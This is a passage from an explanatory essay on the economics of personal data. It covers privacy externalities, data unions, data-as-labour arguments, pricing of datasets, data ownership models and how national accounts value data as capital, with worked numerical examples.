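In one case, everyone wants a new gadget equally and already knows how much. The data teaches consumers nothing, but it reveals to the producer what they would pay. In the other case, people have different needs for a medical treatment but share the same misconception about it. Comparing a large number of people reveals the misconception, so each of them can work out how much treatment she really needs. If the misconception is large, their formulas give the following amounts per consumer, in a convenient unit of money:

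| | The gadget | The treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the consumer, before any payment | −$15 | +$3 |
| What the producer would pay for the data | $10 | $10 |
| What the intermediary must pay the consumer | $0 | $15 |
| Gain to consumer and producer together | −$5 | +$13 |
| Does the intermediary trade? | Yes | No |

The intermediary pays nothing for the gadget data, because any one consumer's record adds nothing to what the others' records already show. In the treatment case, a consumer benefits from the pooled data but would benefit more by withholding her own. She could still use everyone else's data to correct her misconception, while the producer would know nothing about her own needs. The intermediary would have to pay her $15 to share her data, but the producer will pay only $10.

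Bergemann and colleagues also find that weak correlation protects people only if the buyer wants to know about them individually. If the intermediary removes the names and sells only information about total demand, each consumer's payment tends towards zero as the market grows, because one more record barely changes an average. The total paid to all consumers stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue grows with the number of consumers. When the data identifies people, payments shrink to zero only when everyone wants exactly the same thing.

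Some people gain when a company knows more about them, for example because it shows them better products. Ichihashi finds that the externality benefits them. If someone would gain $5 from being known, a monopolist might try to charge her $5 to take her data. But if other people's data already reveals everything relevant about her, she can refuse to pay and still get the better products. If the data were complementary, she would have to pay, because the company could learn nothing without hers.

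The same disclosure can also help one person and hurt another. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models a retailer that tells an insurer something about one customer, which leads the insurer to revise its estimates for similar people. Suppose some people would pay $3 for a policy and the rest only $1. The insurer earns more by charging $3 if it thinks the chance that a customer would pay $3 is above one in three. If the retailer's data raises the estimate for one person from 30 to 35 percent and lowers it for another from 35 to 30 percent, the first person's quote rises from $1 to $3 and the second's falls from $3 to $1. Neither needs to have dealt with the retailer. This effect disappears under perfect competition between insurers, because they could not charge more to people who are willing to pay more.

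### Bargaining and competition

Take-it-or-leave-it offers give the platform all the bargaining power. Ana would get a higher price if she could make the offer instead, but Ben's sale would still lower it. If Ben kept his history, hers would add $90.50 to the app's earnings, $50 from better predictions about her and $40.50 from better predictions about him. If he had already sold, hers would add only $34.90. His sale therefore lowers the most the app would pay her as well as the least she would accept.

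Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers when more than one is consistent with rational behaviour, an advantage that is harder to justify. When Ana and Ben each value their privacy at $200, the app's offer of $44.40 works only if each expects the other to accept. If Ana expected Ben to refuse, she would refuse too, because by selling she would lose privacy she values at $100. It is therefore rational for both to accept or for both to refuse.

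The app could avoid relying on these expectations by paying Ana the full $100 and then offering Ben $44.40, but the total of $144.40 is more than the $125.40 it earns from the data, so it wouldn't buy. If they each valued their privacy at $150, the same approach would cost $108.30, and the app would make a profit even though the sale does more harm than good. Harmful sales can therefore happen without these expectations, although the expectations affect how often they happen. Bergemann and colleagues call this approach "divide and conquer" and show that its extra cost per person becomes negligible in very large markets.

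Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem either. In Acemoglu and colleagues' two-platform model, people choose which platform to join, and each platform is more useful when more people are on it. Some may join the smaller one to avoid others whose data reveals information about them. This can raise the price of their data, but it separates people who would be better off on the same platform, and total welfare can be lower than under a monopoly. If people benefit enough from being together, an efficient outcome with everyone on one platform becomes possible but isn't guaranteed.

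*Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti, Liu and Perego, 2024) removes both the buyer's power to set prices and the correlation between people's data, and finds that the market can still fail. It studies a platform like the one in *The Value of Data Records*, which mixes shoppers who would pay $1 with some who would pay $2 so that the seller charges them all $1. Suppose the platform values each dollar its shoppers save as much as a dollar of its own. It would pay up to $1 for another $1 shopper's record, because that record lets it save one more $2 shopper a dollar. The $2 shopper also gains that dollar, so the record is worth $2 to the platform and the $2 shopper together. If the $1 shopper wants at least $1.50 for her record, she won't sell it, although society would gain if she did.

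The market produces too little data in this case and too much in Ana and Ben's. To deal with the failure they find, Galperti and colleagues propose a data union that would collect its members' records, decide which ones to sell and share out the proceeds. It could pay the $1 shopper to take part because it would also count what the $2 shopper gains. A union could similarly help Ana and Ben. If it sold their histories only as a pair, it would weigh the app's $88.80 against the whole $250.80 of lost privacy and turn the offer down.

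### Whether sellers think of others

All these models assume that people ignore how their own sales affect others. Gerhards, Friehe and Weber (2025), in *Keep them out of It!*, tested this assumption in an online experiment where selling one's data could expose another participant to a personalized price. People were less willing to sell when this could happen. According to King's Business School's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025), participants asked for about €0.60 more when the expected loss to the other person was €2.

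So sellers counted each euro of harm to others as roughly 30 cents. That would reduce excessive selling but not eliminate it. Participants asked for about the same amount whether the harm was certain or only 50 percent likely, which suggests that they were following a rule against exposing others rather than estimating the damage. In the experiment they knew that one particular person could lose money, whereas someone who accepts an app's terms of service exposes many strangers slightly and may not think of them at all.

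Reminding participants to consider what was appropriate reduced their willingness to sell by 10 to 12.5 percent. Showing them what another participant had done made them more willing to sell on average. If this also happens outside the experiment, news that others have sold could increase sales even among people who don't work out how much privacy they have left.

The experiment tested concern for other people, not the central prediction that Ana will accept less for her data after Ben sells his. Researchers could test that prediction directly by randomly varying how much a buyer already knows about participants from other people's data, telling participants that amount, and then making real offers for their data.

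### Selling without exposing the neighbours

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that people give their data to a trusted mediator instead of the platform. The mediator removes from each record anything that would help predict someone else, and passes on only the records of people who want to sell. In the two-person case, it would subtract nine-tenths of Ana's record from Ben's. The result shows how Ben differs from what one would expect from Ana's shopping, and it is useless for predicting her spending.

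If Ana and Ben both sell, the app can reverse the transformation and learn as much as it would have from the original histories. But it has to pay more, because Ana could now keep her spending completely private by refusing. If she values full privacy at $100, she asks for $62.70 instead of $22.20. If she values it at $200, she asks for $125.40, but the app would earn only $62.70 from knowing that much about her, so it no longer buys her data.

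The transformation is *S̃* = Σ⁻¹*S*, where *S* is the list of everyone's records and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the quantities the platform wants to predict. It hides the people who refuse to sell their data, but when they are very similar to the people who sell, it must also reduce what the platform learns about the sellers, although Acemoglu and colleagues state that it doesn't. If the app could predict Ben's spending accurately, it could use the correlation of 0.9 to predict Ana's too. Only 0.19 of the variance in his spending is unrelated to hers (1 − 0.9²), so a record that reveals nothing about her can't leak more than 0.19 about him. With histories as noisy as theirs, his transformed record leaks about 0.02, compared with 0.50 from the original.

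If Ben sells and Ana refuses, protecting her removes nearly all the value of his data. The paper's claim that the scheme always does at least as well as an unregulated market depends on avoiding that loss, so the claim can fail for people this similar. The scheme still can't do worse than closing the market, because people who refuse lose nothing and people who sell get full compensation. It would work best when those who refuse have little in common with those who sell, although they also need the least protection in that case.

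The mediator also needs Ana's history in order to subtract it from Ben's. She has to give a complete copy to someone to stop the app from guessing at it, which makes sense only if she trusts the mediator much more than the app. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs a fully trusted mediator and leave open whether people would trust one. (They also show that a separate tax on each person's sale could produce the best outcome, but the government would have to know how much everyone values privacy.)

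Other proposals restrict what companies may infer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests banning certain uses, removing the data that makes the inferences possible, or using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no result depends much on any one person's record. Differential privacy would hide Ana's own record well but would not help her much here, because the app could still learn from thousands of people like Ben what someone like her tends to buy.

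Sun proposes letting each customer decide whether a seller may use another person's record to set the price she pays. In Sun's model, this does better than either banning disclosure or allowing all of it, because a customer would agree when the record would lower her price and refuse when it would raise it. However, a regulator enforcing this right would have to find out which records influenced each quote, which would be difficult if the insurer used an algorithm trained on millions of customers.

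## Other reasons why price and contribution differ

Ana's price fell after Ben sold because their histories overlap, but price can differ from contribution even when people have nothing in common. The size of the gap depends on who can see the price, how many buyers there are, and what happens to copies of the data. Most of these factors lower the price, but a few raise it above what the data adds to an algorithm.

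### The discount on a kettle

Veldkamp argues that most purchases are two transactions with one price. A customer buys a product and sells data about the purchase, so the listed price is the product's price minus a payment for the data. Firms offer this discount because lower prices bring in more customers and therefore more data.

Suppose a kettle costs a shop $20 to supply, and the record of who bought it is worth $3 to the shop. Each recorded sale then effectively costs the shop $17, and competition between shops will bring the price down to about that. A shop with no rivals passes on less of the $3. If the number of buyers falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $30, keeping records lowers that shop's most profitable price by only $1.50, from $25 to $23.50.

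| | Price if the shop keeps no record | Price if it does | Payment for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing shops | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| One shop without rivals | $25 | $23.50 | $1.50 |

Customers see only the middle column of prices. Veldkamp compares them to a tourist who pays $18 for a lunch that should cost $3. The tourist learns the right price within a few days, but people who sell data this way never see a price they could learn from. Veldkamp thinks they get less for their data as a result.

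That doesn't quite follow when shops compete. Customers who have never thought about data can still choose a price of $17 over $18, so the shop that gives back more of the $3 wins the sale. In the table, the single shop's customers lose $1.50 because the shop has no rivals, and they would lose that amount even if they knew all about the data.

Bundling does more damage when customers value privacy differently. A customer who values the privacy of her purchase at $8 pays $17 for the kettle and loses that privacy. She would rather pay $20 and leave no record, and the shop would earn just as much.

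Veldkamp therefore proposes that firms post two prices, one that includes the right to use the data and one that doesn't. The private customer would be $5 better off, and everyone else would learn that their data earns them $3. Posted prices would be higher than people are used to. In a model by Jones and Tonetti where consumers own their data and sell it themselves, the posted price of goods is about 5 percent above what people pay net of their income from data.

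But a firm that has to post a private price can still set it too high. The shop without rivals could keep charging $23.50 with data and charge $40 without it. The posted discount would be $16.50, though nobody would get any more for their data. AT&T's $29 discount for monitored browsing may have been partly of this kind. A rule about posting prices would probably also have to limit the gap between the two prices, and a regulator would need some idea of what the data contributes to set that limit.

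The discount may also be temporary. Cong and Mayer's *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms* (2023) models two platforms that start with low prices to attract users and their data. The data improves the service, and a platform that gets ahead can charge more later. Users who looked only at the first year's prices would overestimate what they got for their data.

### Paying everyone for the last record

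A buyer can pay each person exactly what her data adds and still pay much less than all the data together is worth. If the shopping app paid each of its million users the 10 cents a year that Ana's history adds, it would spend $100,000 on data that brings in $4 million.

The shortfall comes from diminishing returns, and it can be large even for algorithms that keep improving with more data. Jones and Tonetti collected five estimates of how errors in image recognition fall as the number of training images grows. On average, the error rate was proportional to the number of images raised to the power −0.082, so ten times as many images would cut it by about 17 percent. Suppose a service's earnings were proportional to one divided by its error rate. Paying for every image at the value of the last one would then use up 8.2 percent of the earnings. (Jones and Tonetti warn that there is no particular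 reason why productivity should follow the error rate so neatly.)

This gap between price and contribution can arise without anyone being cheated, and nobody has been cheated here. Wages work similarly in the textbook model of a competitive labour market. Each worker earns what one more worker would add, and the rest goes to whoever supplies the other inputs, or to customers if competition forces prices down. Not all of the remaining 92 percent is due to the data, since the service also needs engineers and computers.

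The argument reverses for complementary data. Suppose two people's records earn a platform $12 together and nothing apart. Each record adds $12 if the platform already has the other, so paying both people their marginal contribution would cost $24, twice what the records earn. Either person could hold out for nearly the full $12.

### Data as labour

Buyer power can push the price below even the marginal contribution. In a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, the buyer can keep the price down by buying less. Suppose 100 people each have a record worth $10 to an app, however many others sell theirs, and the lowest prices they would accept are spread evenly from $0 to $10. If many apps competed, they would bid the price up to $10 and everyone would sell. A single app earns the most by offering $5. Fifty people sell, and the app makes $250. The other 50 keep records that they value at $7.50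 on average, $2.50 less than the app does, so a total gain of $125 is lost.

The general formula for a single buyer's best price is

price = contribution of one more record × *e*/(1 + *e*)

where *e* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 percent. In the example *e* is 1, which gives half of $10.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argue that large technology companies have this kind of power over their users. They want society to treat data as the product of users' work instead of as something companies find. In a commentary with the same title, Lanier and Weyl trace the present arrangement to the internet's founders, who wanted information to be free, and to a few companies that worked out how to profit from that and grew enormous. Lanier and Weyl expect people to supply better data if they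 are paid for it, just as workers respond to wages.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, randomly varied the pay they offered online workers for identical small tasks. They found an elasticity of around 0.1, which means that cutting the pay drove few workers away. By the formula, a buyer could pay these workers about an eleventh of what their work was worth. But these workers knew they were working and could see the pay, whereas a shopper's history is a by-product of shopping, and she may produce the same history whether or not anyone pays her. The case for better data is therefore stronger for reviews and labelled images than for a phone's location history.

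A bigger difficulty is that more competition would raise the price only to the marginal contribution. If ten shopping apps competed for Ana's history, each might still gain only 10 cents from it. She would have to bargain together with other users to get close to $4, which is why people who think of data as labour also propose data unions.

In an extract from their book *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl describe how such a union might work. The union would recruit members by promising higher payments, then threaten Facebook or Google with a strike. Members could stay away for a day, or they could log in through the union's own platform, which would shut off their accounts during a strike so that nobody could break it. A strike would also be a boycott, because the people who supply the data also see the ads. The shopping app would lose $4 million a year if its million users withdrew only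 their histories, but it would lose all $12 million of its commissions if they stopped shopping.

The union would also check the quality of its members' data and could license it to many companies at once. Lanier and Weyl suggest a minimum data wage as well. To support the case for a union, Posner and Weyl cite research by the economic historian Robert Allen that British wages hardly rose during the Industrial Revolution until unions appeared. They concede that so much else was changing that it is hard to separate cause from effect.

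They also admit that data unions might abuse their power, which would be considerable if a union could lock people out of their own accounts. Strikers would have to give up a service they like, while the company would keep the model already trained on their data. Unless the law made the company delete or retrain the model, a short strike would reduce the company's ad revenue but barely affect the model's accuracy.

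Cong and Mayer give a more formal case for a union. In their model, users ignore how their data improves the service for others and helps one platform dominate. Evenly matched platforms end up with too little data, while a platform with a big enough advantage can end up with too much. A union can subsidize sharing in the first case and tax it in the second, and it always makes users better off. The model assumes that the union knows which case it is in and wants only what is best for users. A real union would have to find out which case it is in, and its officials would have interests of their own.

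### Buying data unseen

A company buying a dataset from another company can't judge how useful the data is without trying it, and once it has trained a model, it no longer needs the data and has little reason to pay. Castro Fernandez, Subramaniam and Franklin (2020), in *Data Market Platforms*, point out that sellers on exchanges such as Dawex and Snowflake set prices without knowing what the data is worth to buyers, and buyers pay without knowing whether it will help. The price can therefore be higher or lower than the data's value to the buyer.

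If bad datasets are common, though, good ones sell for less than they are worth, or not at all. Suppose half the datasets on an exchange are worth $100 to a buyer and half are worth nothing, and the buyer can't tell them apart. The buyer would pay at most $50, the average value, for any of them. If a good dataset costs $60 to prepare, its owner won't prepare it. Soon only the worthless ones remain, and buyers who realize this will pay nothing.

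A buyer could offer to pay afterwards according to how much the data helped, but would then have a reason to understate how much it did. Castro Fernandez and colleagues propose an arbiter between buyer and sellers. The buyer might offer a sum for data that lets its model reach at least 80 percent accuracy. The arbiter combines data from several sellers, tests it, and charges the buyer only if the model reaches that accuracy. When combining the data, the arbiter could also convert one seller's temperatures from Fahrenheit to match another's.

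This works best when the buyer has a definite task and can say beforehand what success is worth. A company exploring data hoping to find something interesting can't do that. Both sides also have to trust the arbiter, which sees the seller's data before anyone has paid for it.

The inspection problem doesn't explain why people get so little for their data from the apps they use. The company that runs an app sees its users' data every day and can run experiments to find out what the data contributes, as Alibaba did. If anything, users don't know what they are selling.

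### Selling the same data again

Data can be copied at almost no cost, and *Data sales and data dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025) shows that this can greatly reduce what a seller earns, even if nobody else has similar data. Suppose a dataset is worth $100 to a company that has it to itself, $40 each to two companies that compete with each other, $10 each to three and nothing to four. The seller would earn the most by selling only one copy, for $100. But after that sale, it would gain by selling a second copy, and then a third. The first buyer expects this and offers only $10, so the seller ends up with $30 from three sales.

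A contract that forbids further sales might not help much. The seller could rename the dataset, combine some columns or add a little noise, and the first buyer would struggle to prove that it was the same data.

Subscriptions are a better solution. If the first customer pays by the year, adding a second would reduce each customer's annual fee from $100 to $40. The seller would then collect $80 instead of $100, so it has a reason to stop at one. Liu and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of over 3,000 data products on Datarade, an online data marketplace, were available by subscription and 64 percent for a one-time fee (many were sold both ways). Older and better-funded sellers were more likely to use subscriptions, as the model predicts for firms that don't need cash quickly.

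These correlations fit the model, but many buyers may want a subscription simply because they need fresh data. Extra copies don't always reduce the value of data. Zhang and colleagues note that people who work together can benefit when others have the same data.

Liu and colleagues warn that low prices for data remove the reason to produce good data. In their model, consumers do better under subscriptions, even though the seller earns higher profits, because the seller invests more in quality.

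### Who should own the data

A company that uses its data to compete may refuse to sell it. Suppose a driver's records would help each of ten carmakers earn an extra $30. Tesla has the records and could sell them to a rival for up to $30, but it expects to lose $50 in future profits if the rival's cars improve. So Tesla keeps them, and the other nine carmakers go without $270 worth of data. If the driver owned the records, she could sell them to all ten. As Jones and Tonetti explain in *Consumers should own their data*, she would pay more for her Tesla, because the company would no longer get exclusive data with the sale.

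Their full model compares four arrangements across a whole economy. These are the results of the numerical example in the 2019 version:

| Who controls the data | Share of its own customers' data a firm uses | Share of data that other firms use | Welfare, compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
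| Firms, with sales of data banned | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

A welfare figure of 92.5 percent means that people are as well off as they would be in the best outcome with 7.5 percent less consumption. Firms that own data use all of it themselves because they don't bear the loss of privacy. They share little of it with other firms because they fear that a competitor will replace them. Consumers who own their data don't have that fear, but they sell slightly too little because firms' markups on goods keep the price of data too low.

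Jones and Tonetti say the example is not calibrated to the American economy. It assumes that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm, which makes a ban on sales look disastrous. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that many companies can't use even their own data, let alone another company's. The assumption is more reasonable among carmakers or among hospitals than between a bakery and a bank.

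The advantage of consumer ownership also depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that consumers can't promise to sell their data to only one firm. Without this limit on contracts, the Coase theorem would apply, and it wouldn't matter who owned the data at the start, because bargaining would move it to where it is worth most. Tesla, for example, might put an exclusive licence in the contract for every car, and the data would be as hard for other firms to get as if Tesla owned it.

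Cong and Mayer are more pessimistic about consumer ownership because the platforms in their model have to invest in collecting data. When users can sell the same data to every platform, no platform gains much advantage from collecting it, so they all invest less. Jones and Tonetti's conclusion is more convincing for data that is a free by-product. Where somebody first has to install sensors or clean up medical records, broad sharing could leave less data to share.

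### Prices above contribution

A buyer may pay for data that doesn't improve its algorithm today. If a dataset has a one in ten chance of being worth $100 to some future product, $10 is a fair price. Speculation pushes the price above the data's expected contribution only if buyers are too optimistic. Investors once valued 23andMe at $400 per customer, partly for uses of its data that never earned much.

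Keeping data away from a rival can also be worth more than using it. Suppose a dataset would add $2 million to the profits of the leading shopping app and $3 million to those of a smaller one. If the smaller app got it, the leader would lose $5 million. The leader would therefore pay up to $7 million for exclusive rights, but it can outbid the smaller app with just over $3 million. That price is higher than the $2 million the data adds to the leader's profits, and the data goes to the company that gains less from using it. In Cong and Mayer's model, when platforms can trade data, the stronger one buys from the weaker one and price competition between them falls, which they call "data collusion".

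Some of what companies pay for data buys protection from lawsuits. Authors and newspapers have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission. Suppose a company has already trained a model on an archive without a licence and faces a 10 percent risk of a $50 million judgment. Using the archive from now on would add $1 million to its profits. It should be willing to pay up to $6 million for a deal that covers both, with $5 million to settle the old claim and $1 million to keep using the archive. At that price, it would be paying six times what further use of the archive adds to its profits. We can't tell how much of the $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit is for legal protection.

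### Three different complaints

People who say that personal data is too cheap may mean that the price is inefficient, that it divides the gains unfairly, or that people never truly chose to sell their data. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other two unsolved.

A price is inefficient if it leaves data in the wrong place, such as when a carmaker hoards records that would make other cars safer. Whether Ana gets 10 cents or $4 doesn't affect efficiency if the app uses her history in the same way. Galperti and colleagues make the same point about their model, in which payments for data only divide the gains between the platform and consumers. A remedy for inefficiency has to change what people do with the data. For the shopper who wanted $1.50 for a record worth $1 to the platform, a subsidy of 50 cents would make up the difference, and a charge on other kinds of records could pay for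 it. Galperti and colleagues also suggest letting the price of a record depend on how the buyer will use it.

The fairness complaint is about who gets the $4 million. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, once called for a "data dividend" for the state's citizens, according to Noema's *Data As Labor*. Paying each of the app's users a $4 dividend would address this complaint even if it didn't change any recommendations. But it wouldn't get Tesla to share its records, and it would still pay someone who had never wanted the app to have her history.

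She needs a way to refuse without giving up too much, such as a private version at a reasonable price or a right to withdraw her history later. Paying people more doesn't replace giving them a choice. If the app that took 100 histories and sent everyone $1 had sent everyone $600 instead, it would have more than covered what even the most reluctant people lost, but it still would have taken their histories without asking. Asking doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though, since Ana and Ben both agreed to sales that left them worse off.

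The remedies can also interfere with one another. A law that let firms keep their customers' data but not pass it on would protect people from sales they never agreed to. Tonetti told the American Economic Association that this protects privacy "in a really costly way", because it also prevents people who would gladly let ten hospitals use their scans from doing so.

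## Counting data as capital

The shopping app's million histories add $4 million to this year's commissions, and many of them will still be useful next year. Economists call something that helps to produce output for more than a year a capital asset, and by that definition the histories are one, like a delivery van. A company adds to its stock of data by collecting more (investment), and the stock loses value as the data ages (depreciation):

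stock at the end of the year = (1 − δ) × stock at the start + investment

Here δ is the share of its value that the stock loses in a year.

Ana's shopping history loses value because she changes. She already has her tent, and she may have moved house or had a child. The record itself doesn't wear out as a van does, and a computer can read it just as easily after ten years. Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, point out that the more precise knowledge is, the faster it ages. Suppose demand for umbrellas shifts a little every year, which adds 1 to the squared error of any forecast that relies on last year's data. If a shop's squared error rises from 1 to 2, its precision (one divided by the squared error) halves. If it rises from 4 to 5, precision falls by only a fifth.

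The whole stock of data is worth more than it contributes in one year. If the app stopped collecting data today and its old histories became a third less useful each year, they would bring in $4 million in the first year, $2.7 million in the second and $1.8 million in the third. At an interest rate of 5 percent, all the future sums together are worth about $10.4 million now. Published estimates look so far apart partly because some are for a year's investment and others are for the whole stock.

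### Five ways to measure it

Veldkamp describes five approaches to measuring the value of data. Two rest on prices and three on contribution:

| Approach | What an analyst would look at in the shopping app | What the result rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices | The broker's 50 cents per history | Price |
| Revenue | Commissions with and without the histories | Contribution |
| Complementary inputs | Spending on the people and computers that work with the data | Contribution, inferred from spending |
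| Correlated behaviour | How well the recommendations match what people buy | Contribution |
| Cost accounting | The bills for collecting the data, plus any discounts given in return for it | Price paid to obtain the data |

The revenue approach is the most direct, but it requires knowing what the company would have earned without the data. Alibaba could find out by not using personal data for a day, but analysts outside a company usually need a model to estimate it. Veldkamp thinks building such a model is feasible in finance, where investors use data for the fairly narrow purpose of buying assets that will earn high returns.

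The complementary inputs approach relies on the fact that data is useless without people and computers to work on it. A firm that hires many analysts at high salaries presumably has data worth analysing. Columbia Business School describes research in which Veldkamp and a co-author infer the value of firms' data from hiring, without seeing the data. Suppose a firm pays its analysts $400,000 a year, and evidence from similar firms suggests that analysts account for 40 percent of the value of what they produce. Their output is then worth $1 million, of which the data accounts for up to $600,000. The estimate will be too high if the firm hired analysts because its competitors did.

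One way to detect a firm's information is to check whether its actions correlate with what later turns out to be profitable. If a shop always stocks up on umbrellas just before a wet week, it probably has a good forecast. The stronger the correlation, the more the firm must have known. This measures the quality of the information, and converting that into a monetary value takes another step.

Cost accounting values data by adding up the bills for it. Veldkamp calls it the simplest of the five approaches in theory but the hardest in practice, because free services and hidden discounts come without a bill. National statisticians have chosen it anyway, though they leave out most of the hidden discounts.

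### What the new national accounts include

The System of National Accounts is the international rulebook for calculating GDP and a country's stock of capital. Under the 2008 edition, statisticians counted the cost of organizing data into a database as capital, but not the cost of obtaining the data. According to a draft of the Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, the people who wrote that edition thought of data as information that exists before anyone records it, and they didn't want to count knowledge itself as capital.

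The 2025 edition treats data as something people produce by observing the world and recording what they find. When the app company digitally records that Ana bought a tent, it produces data, though it did not produce the fact itself. The record counts as an asset if it brings an economic benefit and the company uses it for more than a year.

Records that a company keeps only to run its business don't count as capital. Payroll records, for example, exist to pay employees, but they can become a data asset if the company stores them to study how pay affects productivity. Analysis doesn't count either. Cleaning up a table of purchases is part of producing data, but working out from the table that people who buy tents want sleeping mats is a use of data. Statisticians record data for training an AI system separately from the system itself, unless the data has no other use.

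Much behavioural data, such as the browsing records behind a targeted ad, is useful for only a few days. In principle, its cost is an ordinary expense, not an investment. But companies rarely know how much of their spending goes on short-lived data, so the task team recommends counting all the data companies produce for themselves as investment and assuming an average life of five years.

When companies produce data for their own use, statisticians value it by what it cost to produce, as they do with in-house software, because it isn't sold and so has no price. They can estimate that cost from figures on jobs and wages, which most countries already collect. To value the data by its contribution, they would have to estimate what every company would have earned without it. The task team also wants countries to use the same method so that their results are comparable.

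### A sum of costs

A report for the UK government uses the phrase "factory within a factory" for in-house data production. Statisticians estimate what this inner factory costs to run. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, uses this formula, as Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, explains:

cost = α × Σ (τ × *W* × *E*)

For each occupation, *E* is the number of employees, *W* their average pay and τ the share of their time spent producing data. The factor α raises the total to cover computers, electricity, bought-in services and a return on capital. The BEA estimates α from the ratio of total output to labour costs in two computing industries.

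Suppose the shopping app employs three people who work on data. The time shares here are the BEA's own, and α is 2:

| Employee | Yearly pay | Time spent producing data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | $100,000 | 60% | $60,000 |
| Data scientist | $135,000 | 40% | $54,000 |
| Data entry keyer | $40,000 | 90% | $36,000 |
| Labour cost | | | $150,000 |
| Total cost (labour × 2) | | | $300,000 |

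The BEA gets the time shares mostly from job advertisements. It selects occupations that plausibly produce data, then checks how many of the ads for each one mention skills such as digitization or database management. It also subtracts work it already counts elsewhere, such as research. If 40 percent of an occupation's work appears to be data production but 20 percent of its members mainly do research, the share falls to 40 × 0.8 = 32 percent. These shares are rough because an ad that mentions a skill doesn't show how many hours a week the job requires it.

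Under the old rules, statisticians counted most of the $300,000 as a cost of running the app. They now treat the company as if it had made a dataset and sold it to itself, which raises GDP. The BEA assumes that data loses a third of its value each year, so if the company spends $300,000 every year, its recorded stock of data will approach $900,000, where annual depreciation equals annual investment. That is less than a tenth of the $10.4 million that the histories are worth when valued by their contribution.

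Part of the gap exists because users' histories cost the company almost nothing. A late draft of *Chapter 22*, the digitalization chapter of the UN's new rulebook, states that agreeing to data collection is not a form of production. Ana does no work by letting the app record her purchases, so she has no output to count.

If the company paid her, however, the payment would be part of the cost of the data. Suppose it gave each of its million users $1 a year for permission to keep their histories. Its recorded investment would rise from $300,000 to $1.3 million, although it would have exactly the same data as before. (Statisticians would classify the users' income as rent, even though they don't regard a person's right to privacy as an asset that could earn rent.)

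The free app itself is only partly missing from GDP. Shops pay the commissions and recover them through the prices of tents and mats, so household spending already includes the cost of running the app, but not the $60 a year that the app is worth to Ana. The UN draft lets countries publish supplementary accounts that show households consuming free services directly, but these would not change GDP.

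### Official estimates

Santiago Calderón estimates that American companies and government agencies invested $205 billion in data and databases for their own use in 1997 and $875 billion in 2024. The accumulated stock was worth $1,966 billion that year. Counting data as capital raises measured economic growth between 2002 and 2024 from an average of 2.14 to 2.21 percent a year. The effect is small because investment in data was already large at the start of the period. Much of the new investment also only replaces old data, since depreciation came to about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2024.

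Professional and technical services, government, and finance invested the most in data. The information industry, which includes many of the companies best known for their data, invested less than any of these. This is expected, because the estimates are based on payrolls. A government office that employs thousands of clerks to enter records has a large investment by this measure, while a platform may have a modest one because its users enter the data themselves.

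Statistics Canada's first experimental estimates, published in 2019, put Canadian investment in data, databases and data science at 29 to 40 billion Canadian dollars in 2018, and the stock at 157 to 218 billion. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how much of their time workers spend on data. The figures include data science, so they cover some analysis that the 2025 rules exclude. The agency has since refined its assumptions, according to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (ISI World Statistics Congress, 2025).

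Most countries have not yet changed their official GDP. UN guidance sets 2029–2030 as the target for adopting the new rules, and the BEA's figures are experimental, published partly to get comments. Info-Europa's *Manual sobre la medición de datos en el Sistema de Cuentas Nacionales* (2026) announced the final version of the handbook, which came out in early 2026. The handbook is meant to give countries a common starting point, and its draft includes a list of occupations and time shares for countries that have none of their own. A country that uses this list can produce an estimate quickly, but it assumes that its clerks and engineers divide their time as they do elsewhere.

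### Looking for data in better forecasts

Bhutani and colleagues argue that statisticians should measure what data achieves instead of what it costs. They treat the accuracy of a company's sales forecasts as a sign of how well the company predicts everything else that affects its revenue, such as costs and the success of its marketing. This is a version of the correlated behaviour approach.

One study compared 12,525 annual sales forecasts by listed companies with the companies' actual sales, and estimated how well someone could have predicted those sales from past sales alone. The median company's private data reduced the uncertainty in its forecast, measured as squared error, by 71 percent. A 1 percent reduction in the error was associated with 0.011 percent more gross profit, so the whole reduction was associated with about 1.4 percent more.

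Profitable companies tend to collect more data, so a simple comparison of companies would make data look more useful than it is. Using a model that accounts for this, Bhutani and colleagues value the new data a company acquires at about $700 per employee a year, in 2002 dollars. If all American employers acquired data worth that much per worker, the country's yearly investment in data would be about 0.75 percent of GDP.

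They double this to 1.5 percent because they think GDP misses bartered data twice. Suppose a café gives a customer a $1 sandwich in return for $1 worth of data. If each had paid the other in cash, statisticians would have recorded $1 of consumption and $1 of investment, but they record nothing for the barter. Papanikolaou (2026), in *Discussion of The Missing Value of Data*, notes that most intangible investment goes unrecorded, like the café's data, so only the missing sandwich is specific to barter.

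The economist John Fernald disputes the doubling in *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"* (2026). He gives the example of a food company that pays each member of a focus group $100. The company gets data, the participants get cash, and GDP includes whatever they buy with that cash. His other example is a pharmacy that gives loyalty-card holders two $10 bottles of shampoo for the price of one. He argues that statisticians are right to record two bottles at $5 each.

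The focus group shows that payments for data aren't always missing from GDP. The shampoo example is less convincing. If the shopper gave up data worth $10 to get the discount, she paid $20 in total for the two bottles. But pharmacies also use discounts to attract people who would otherwise shop elsewhere, and nobody knows how much of the $10 was for the data. Bhutani and colleagues assume that companies pay customers the full value of their data, or slightly less if the companies have market power, but they don't observe any such payments.

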